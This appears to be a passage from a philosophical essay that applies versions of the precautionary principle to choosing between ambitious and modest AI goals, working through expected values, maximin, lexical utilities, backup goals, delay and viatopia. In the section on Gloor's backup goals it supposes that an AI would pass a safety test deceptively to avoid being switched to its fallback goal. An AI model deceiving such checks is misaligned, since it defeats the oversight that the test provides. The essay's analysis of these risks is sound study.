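Manson objects to a very strong version of the precautionary principle that he calls the *catastrophe principle*, under which the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to require a remedy. He compares it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering. Critics of the wager reply that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe in order to avoid suffering. Similarly, any precaution could itself cause a catastrophe.

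In the running example this happens as soon as x is negative. The principle forbids the ambitious target because it could end in a near miss, and it forbids the modest target, which was supposed to be the remedy, for the same reason. It also forbids building neither if survivors might later build a cruel AI. Maximin at least ranks these options by how bad their worst outcomes are, whereas the catastrophe principle forbids an option with a worst outcome of −20 just as it forbids one with a worst outcome of −100.

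Critics object that weak versions of the precautionary principle are trivial and strong ones contradict themselves. Steel calls this the *dilemma objection* in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*.

One reply is that a precaution only has to guard against the danger people have in mind. For instance, doctors give surgical patients antibiotics as a precaution against infection, even though heavy use breeds resistant bacteria. Steel sees no justification for ignoring the resistant bacteria. The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Someone who thinks only about sign flips will see the modest target as the careful choice and may never ask who will give an obedient AI its orders.

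### A plausibility threshold

Many defenders of the principle exclude far-fetched harms. Gardiner does this by considering only realistic outcomes, and Shue calls the idea an "anti-paranoia requirement". Hopster adds a rule of *inverse linkage*, under which people need less evidence to act against a worse harm, provided that the harm meets the minimum standard of plausibility.

Hopster thinks fears about the health effects of 5G phone networks fail the minimum standard, so it doesn't matter how terrible the imagined illness is. Opponents of solar radiation management, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, must likewise first show good grounds for fearing a catastrophe. If they can, even limited evidence should be enough to stop the technology.

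Hopster prefers cost-benefit analysis when the probabilities are clear, so with the stated probabilities he would not use the principle, and the ambitious target would win by 48 to 24. The principle applies when builders have good reason to take near misses seriously but no reliable estimate of their probability. It then rules out the ambitious target if x is 0. If x is negative and both near misses pass the threshold, it rules out both targets, which is why Steel thinks a threshold alone can't answer the dilemma objection.

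One of the two near misses might meet an evidence threshold that the other fails. There is plenty of historical evidence that rulers misuse power cruelly, while the best evidence for a sign flip is an accident with a small language model in 2019. A strict threshold might exclude every near miss at the ambitious target and keep the cruel owner at the modest one, which would make choosing the ambitious target the precautionary measure.

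Inverse linkage can also treat the two targets differently. Suppose builders must avoid a harm if its probability is above 1 divided by its size in points, so that the limit is 1% for a harm of −100 and 5% for a harm of −20. If both near misses have a probability of 2% and x is −20, the rule forbids the ambitious target and allows the modest one. But this rule is equivalent to forbidding any expected loss above 1 point, so it resembles a cost-benefit analysis that ignores benefits.

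Builders must also decide how far to trust the probabilities they compare with the threshold. In Hopster's example, a climate model gives an 18% chance that the West Antarctic ice sheet will begin to collapse by 2050, but the model might be inadequate. He thinks defenders of the principle can find a way to combine the figure with a judgment of its reliability. A forum participant's estimate of a 1 in 30,000 chance of a sign flip is not even based on a model that could be examined, so it is unclear whether builders should treat the risk as very small or as unknown.

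### Steel's consistency and efficiency

Steel's *consistency* condition holds a precaution to the same test as the activity it replaces, excluding the precaution if the version of the principle used to justify it also counts against it. *Efficiency* then favours the least costly of the remaining precautions. Together, these conditions make up what he calls *proportionality*, the idea that a precaution should match the plausibility and severity of the threat.

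Steel lets people adjust the harm, the evidence and the remedy in the precautionary principle to the case. If no version of the principle can consistently recommend an action, the principle can't justify it. He mentions the 2003 American invasion of Iraq, a pre-emptive war, as an example of what this condition might exclude.

When x is 0, a version of the precautionary principle that forbids outcomes worse than extinction consistently recommends both the modest target and building neither. Efficiency favours the modest target because it gives up 24 points of expected value compared with the ambitious target, while building neither gives up about 33.

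If x is −20, that version also counts against the modest target, but the builders can move the line to −50 so that the modest target passes again. If x is −150, a line at −120 makes the ambitious target the consistent precaution. Builders can always draw a line between two unequal harms, so Steel's conditions can lead to the same target as maximin. If x is −100, the harms are equal and no such line exists. If the evidence for both near misses is also equal, the principle can recommend only building neither target or finding a way to make near misses less likely or less bad.

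This flexibility makes the principle easy to manipulate, because builders could look at the table and then draw whichever line favours the target they wanted. Steel adds a *meta-precautionary principle*, under which people should avoid decision rules that uncertainty can paralyse. That is a reason to prefer a line that yields an answer, but it doesn't show that −50 is a better line than −90.

### Lexical utilities

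The philosophers Paul Bartha and C. Tyler DesRoches rank options instead of forbidding them. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, sets out their model, which gives each option two scores:

EU₁(option) = −(probability of catastrophe)

EU₂(option) = expected value of ordinary costs and benefits

The model ranks options by their first score and uses the second only to break ties. It is called *lexical* because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. Unlike maximin, it takes account of evidence that near misses are rarer under one target than the other.

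The model's ranking of the two targets depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Suppose only outcomes worse than extinction count. When x is 0, the chance of catastrophe is 0.02 for the ambitious target and 0 for the modest one, so the modest target ranks higher. When x is −1, both chances are 0.02, and the ambitious target ranks higher because it has the greater expected value.

If extinction also counts as a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is 0.50 for the ambitious target and 0.20 for the modest one. This rule then favors the modest target for any x of 0 or less. Maxipok makes the same choice when a middling future counts as an OK outcome. Both rules have the weakness of treating a near miss worth −1,000,000 as no worse than extinction.

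The table shows what each version recommends when both near misses have a probability of 0.02.

| Version of the principle | x = 0 | x = −20 | x = −100 | x = −150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe principle, even with a threshold that both near misses pass | Modest | Forbids both | Forbids both | Forbids both |
| Steel's consistency and efficiency | Modest | Modest | Neither | Ambitious |
| Lexical utilities, only outcomes worse than extinction count | Modest | Ambitious | Ambitious | Ambitious |
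| Lexical utilities, extinction also counts | Modest | Modest | Modest | Modest |

Stefánsson objects to sudden jumps like the one between an x of 0 and an x of −1. He imagines a government deciding whether to lock down during a pandemic, where a certain number of intensive-care patients counts as catastrophic. Its experts predict at most one patient fewer than that number, so a large enough economic gain could justify staying open. Then an unreliable adviser predicts one more patient than they did. As long as there is any chance that he is right, no economic gain is large enough to justify staying open.

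Stefánsson grants that human extinction might be a real dividing line, because nearly dying out is very different from dying out. That defence doesn't work for the line between extinction and something worse, because a small increase in suffering can turn a future barely worth having into one slightly worse than nothing.

Making the line vague creates other problems. Suppose each AI design in a series has a slightly worse near miss than the one before it and a slightly better chance of success. If no single step crosses the line, the builders should prefer each design to the one before it. But they should also prefer the first design to the last, because the first has no catastrophic outcome and the last clearly does, so their preferences form a cycle. They could avoid this by holding that neither of two neighbouring designs in the vague zone is permissible. But if those were the only designs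 available, the builders would have no permissible option.

The model also handles tiny probabilities poorly. Before the physics laboratory CERN started its Large Hadron Collider in 2008, critics warned that the collider might create a black hole and destroy humanity. They were almost certainly wrong, but the lexical rule would have required anyone who gave their arguments the slightest credence to cancel the experiment, whatever its benefits. Bartha and DesRoches defend the rule on practical grounds, for decisions where the probabilities and values are too unclear for a more exact method. Stefánsson accepts that the rule might sometimes do better in practice than trying to calculate expected value.

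### Peterson's proof and the premise in dispute

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, argues that no version can reasonably guide decisions that may have fatal outcomes. He proves two theorems. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, concentrates on the second, which shows that four conditions contradict one another:

- *Precaution:* if two options could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, neither negligibly unlikely, and one option is sufficiently more likely to do so, the other option is better.
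- *Archimedean condition:* if a good outcome becomes less likely and a merely acceptable one more likely, some noticeable reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome would make up for this exactly.
- *Dominance:* an option that is at least as good in every state is not worse overall.
- *Total order:* the chooser can rank all the options consistently.

"Fatal" is only a label for outcomes below some cut-off. If it means "worse than extinction", two plans for the ambitious target show where the main conflict lies:

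| | Eutopia | Middling future | Extinction | Near miss | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.480 | 0.020 | 48 |
| Plan B | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.487 | 0.013 | 48 |

Plan B has a slightly lower chance of eutopia and a lower chance of a near miss. The Archimedean condition requires that some trade-off of this kind make the two plans equally good and, judged by expected value, this one does. But if a near miss with probability 0.020 counts as sufficiently more likely than one with probability 0.013, the precaution condition makes plan B strictly better, so the plans can't be equally good.

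Boyer-Kassem rejects the Archimedean condition. Peterson describes the intuition behind the precautionary principle as being that some outcomes are so bad that people should avoid them even if that means giving up enormous benefits. Anyone who shares this intuition already denies that a better chance of eutopia can make up for a higher risk of a near miss, so Boyer-Kassem isn't surprised that the principle conflicts with the Archimedean condition. He also thinks it can be unfair to weigh an economic gain in one place against deaths in another, as the condition allows.

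He also objects that Peterson's precaution condition compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each option. Suppose a repair team can fix a leaking nuclear plant in two ways. One would kill the team in a single state with a probability of 0.15. The other would kill them in any of ten states, each with a probability of 0.05. The condition favours the second, although its total risk is 0.50. The same flaw would make the ambitious target look safer if someone listed sign flips, badly built minds and threats as separate near misses.

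Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, answers the main objection with a much weaker condition, which requires only that in at least one pair of options, the one with the sufficiently higher risk of catastrophe is still acceptable. This condition contradicts the precaution condition without relying on dominance or total order, and it doesn't assume that people can compare every outcome. For example, if builders would accept a rise in the risk of a near miss from 1% to 2% to raise the chance of eutopia from 10% to 90%, they can't also accept Peterson's version of precaution.

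A person can follow the principle without contradicting herself, so "incoherent" is too strong a word for what Peterson proved. But she has to refuse every exchange of this kind, however good the terms, as in the lexical model. Few people would refuse them all, so for most people the theorem is a good reason not to use precaution as an absolute rule.

Stewart suggests considering trade-offs first and precaution second. The builders would keep only the options that have the highest expected value under at least one reasonable set of probabilities. Among these, they would choose the one whose lowest expected value is highest.

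Stewart's two steps can give a different answer from always choosing the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Suppose again that x is −100 and there is a 0.20 chance that exactly one target would end in a near miss, but nobody knows which. The lowest expected values are 12 for the ambitious target and −1.4 for the modest one. Building neither is worth about 15, so builders who compared only the lowest expected values would build neither. But however the 0.20 is divided between the two near misses, at least one target has an expected value above 15. Stewart's first step therefore rules out building neither, and the second selects the ambitious target.

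### One decision or a thousand

In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh applies the principle to the question of whether humanity will survive AI. She argues that it may not require, or even permit, a ban on powerful AI, though a high enough chance of extinction might seem to support one. In her view, the answer depends on how many decisions people consider together.

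Suppose the principle applies to risks above 1%, and a company plans a hundred AI releases that each carry a 0.05% risk of catastrophe. Each release is far below the threshold, so its benefits decide the matter and the principle is likely to recommend going ahead. Together, the releases carry a risk of about 4.9%, so the principle would probably recommend caution. The principle does not determine whether to assess the releases one at a time or together. Vredenburgh thinks the record on climate change is a good reason to expect politicians to assess such risks one at a time.

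The harm can also build up gradually. She compares some AI risks to a financial crisis, in which banks reduce their reserves over many years and nothing seems wrong until a shock brings the system down. Central banks use stress tests to check how well banks would cope with a sudden shock. For this kind of danger, such tests are better than waiting for a warning accident, but researchers have not yet developed similar ones for societies that depend on AI.

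The choice of target can be distorted in the same way. A company might pursue the ambitious target through one major decision and the modest target through thousands of small ones, each giving an obedient AI another limited task. The principle could then rule out the first project and allow the second, even if both carried the same total risk.

### Backup goals and other fail-safes

Precautions can include more than choosing between the two targets as they stand. Turner and Hartzell distinguish *abstinence* (not doing the risky thing), *prevention* (making the harm less likely), *mitigation* (making it less bad) and *amelioration* (repairing the damage afterwards). Amelioration would help little against a near miss, because people would already have lost control. The other three could change the numbers in the table.

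Gloor proposes *fail-safe* measures, which would limit the suffering an AI causes if its builders lose control. Some are preventive. Researchers could first solve the problems that lead to the worst near misses, for example by comparing ways of giving an AI values and working on the one least likely to fail terribly. They could also concentrate on the type of AI whose failures would be worst. Gloor warns against speeding up AI development, which both kinds of work might do as a side effect.

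His main proposal for mitigation is a *backup goal*. Builders give the AI an ambitious main goal and a safety test. If the main goal fails the test, the AI switches to a simpler, less ambitious goal.

The value of the insurance depends on how well the test works. Suppose it detects a share c of near misses but also gives a false alarm in a share f of successful attempts, and suppose the backup goal always produces a middling future worth 30. The ambitious target's expected value is then:

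0.50 × (100 − 70f) + 0.02 × (−100 + 130c) = 48 − 35f + 2.6c

If the test detects 90% of near misses, the backup adds about 2.3 points. A 7% false-alarm rate is enough to cancel that gain, because successes are much more common than near misses in this table. The backup would add up to 14 points more if it also worked after a wide miss, but Gloor expects such measures to be easiest where careful builders have come close to success.

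Under maximin, the backup is no improvement unless the test is perfect, because the worst outcome is still −100 if even one near miss can go undetected. By contrast, if only outcomes worse than extinction count as catastrophes, the lexical rule favours installing the backup even if false alarms prevent eutopia every time, because the backup lowers the chance of catastrophe from 0.02 to 0.002.

Gloor sees two difficulties with the test. People with different values must agree on what it should measure, and the backup must take over in the right circumstances. Agreement could be hard to reach. Someone who cares mostly about preventing suffering might want the backup to take over if one life in a million is miserable, while someone who hopes for eutopia might find that absurd.

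The second difficulty may be greater. A sign flip should be easy to detect, but an AI that fills galaxies with slightly wrong minds has made a mistake its builders didn't notice. If they knew how to test whether those minds were happy, they could have built that knowledge into the main goal. The AI would also have a reason to pass the test deceptively, because the backup would stop it from pursuing its main goal. And the test could share the main goal's faults, just as a single bug reversed both the reward and the penalty in OpenAI's 2019 accident.

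The backup goal could also do harm. Gloor fears that an AI with a simple, easily satisfied goal would have spare resources for running simulations full of suffering minds. He doesn't work out how to choose a backup that avoids this problem.

Gloor suggests *dummy goals* for early research, where nobody expects an AI to become powerful suddenly. These would be easy to program and interesting enough for measuring progress, and would lead to a decent outcome if the AI did suddenly become powerful. Like backup goals, they suit an AI whose builders write its goal directly. They are harder to apply to language models, which learn much of their behaviour from human text.

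### Delay

Builders could also postpone advanced AI while they learn how to make near misses less likely. The principle applies in the same way whether this is called action or inaction. Hopster points out that cutting carbon emissions can be described as taking a precaution or as halting a reckless experiment.

Suppose a delay lowers the ambitious target's risk of a near miss from 0.02 to 0.005 and raises its chance of success by the same amount. Its expected value then rises from 48 to 51, so the delay is worthwhile only if the chance of an unrelated disaster killing everyone in the meantime is below about 6%. A ten-year delay meets this condition if the risk of such a disaster is 0.2% a year, but not if it is 1%.

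Stewart also mentions that slower AI research might postpone a much better life for millions of people. Some would die of diseases that AI could have helped to cure. This loss is tiny compared with the difference between extinction and eutopia, but it is large by any ordinary standard. A strong precautionary principle could therefore count it as a serious harm and forbid the delay.

Delay can increase danger. In the earlier toy model of Tomasik's curve, progress in alignment from 0.1 to 0.25 lowers expected value from −8 to −12.5, because it produces more near misses than successes. Progress to 0.9 raises it to 72. A short delay that ends with alignment only partly solved could therefore be worse than no delay. If a single careful company delays, a less careful one could also take the lead.

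### Viatopia

Another option is *viatopia*, an intermediate state from which MacAskill hopes people could still steer towards a near-best future. He recommended it in his 2025 series *Better Futures* and explained it more fully for Forethought in January 2026. He compares it to climbing to higher ground when lost in the wilderness, where travellers don't know where they should end up but know that a better view will help.

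MacAskill and Toby Ord had earlier proposed a *long reflection*, a stable period in which humanity is safe from disaster and debates what a good life is. A long reflection is one form that the broader idea of viatopia could take. MacAskill contrasts viatopia with solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which he thinks is not enough when many huge problems arrive together. That approach wouldn't settle whether to speed AI up to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security, and it might lead people to take quick gains at the long-term future's expense.

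MacAskill describes a viatopia using Rawls's idea of *primary goods*, things that rational people want whatever else they want. A society's primary goods might include material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and very low levels of catastrophic risk. He would add open options, good conditions for reflecting on values, and debates in which better arguments tend to win. He also wants enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. The list is provisional, and two of its items conflict, since arrangements that are hard to overturn may also be hard to improve.

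### When a modest first step locks in a middling future

A successful attempt at the modest target could produce a viatopia or a dead end. Which one it produces depends largely on who controls the obedient AI and whether later generations can change its instructions. If many groups share control, leave most of space unclaimed and regularly review the AI's limits, eutopia remains possible. If one government uses the AI to stay in power forever, or today's owners permanently divide up the galaxies, the future may stay middling.

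Aiming for a middling future may be safe only while nobody else builds ambitious AI, so the builders might order their AI to stop others from building it. That safety measure would rule out any future that depends on ambitious AI, unless the order expires or people can revoke it, in which case it may only delay such a future.

People might also stop because they are comfortable. The forum post *Viatopia and Buy-In* is more hopeful, arguing that most people are satisfied once their main needs are met, and that with guardrails against catastrophe, humanity would naturally go on to reflect deeply about its future. But satisfied people could just as easily decide that they have no need to change anything, even in a society that scores only 30 out of a possible 100.

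Keeping the route to eutopia open is risky, because people can fail before they reach it. The table shows three possible results of a successful modest attempt when x is 0.

| What follows a successful modest attempt | Value of the success | Expected value of the modest target | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future stays middling forever | 30 | 24 | 0 |
| 60% chance of eutopia later, otherwise it stays middling | 72 | 57.6 | 0 |
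| 60% chance of eutopia later, 10% chance of a near miss, otherwise it stays middling | 59 | 47.2 | −100 |

The modest first step is worth slightly less than an immediate attempt at eutopia in the third row, but more in the second, where the immediate attempt is worth 48. A waystation is therefore most useful if people learn enough there to make a later attempt much safer, and it loses much of its value if they just take the same gamble later.

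In the third row, maximin ranks the permanent middling future above the open one. A builder who follows maximin therefore has a reason to close the route to eutopia as soon as a decent future is secure, even though this halves the modest target's expected value. But closing the route forever would require an authority that nobody could resist, and that authority might later become cruel. The worst outcome of the permanent middling future is then also below 0, and maximin favours that future only if this outcome is milder than the near miss that closing the route was meant to prevent.
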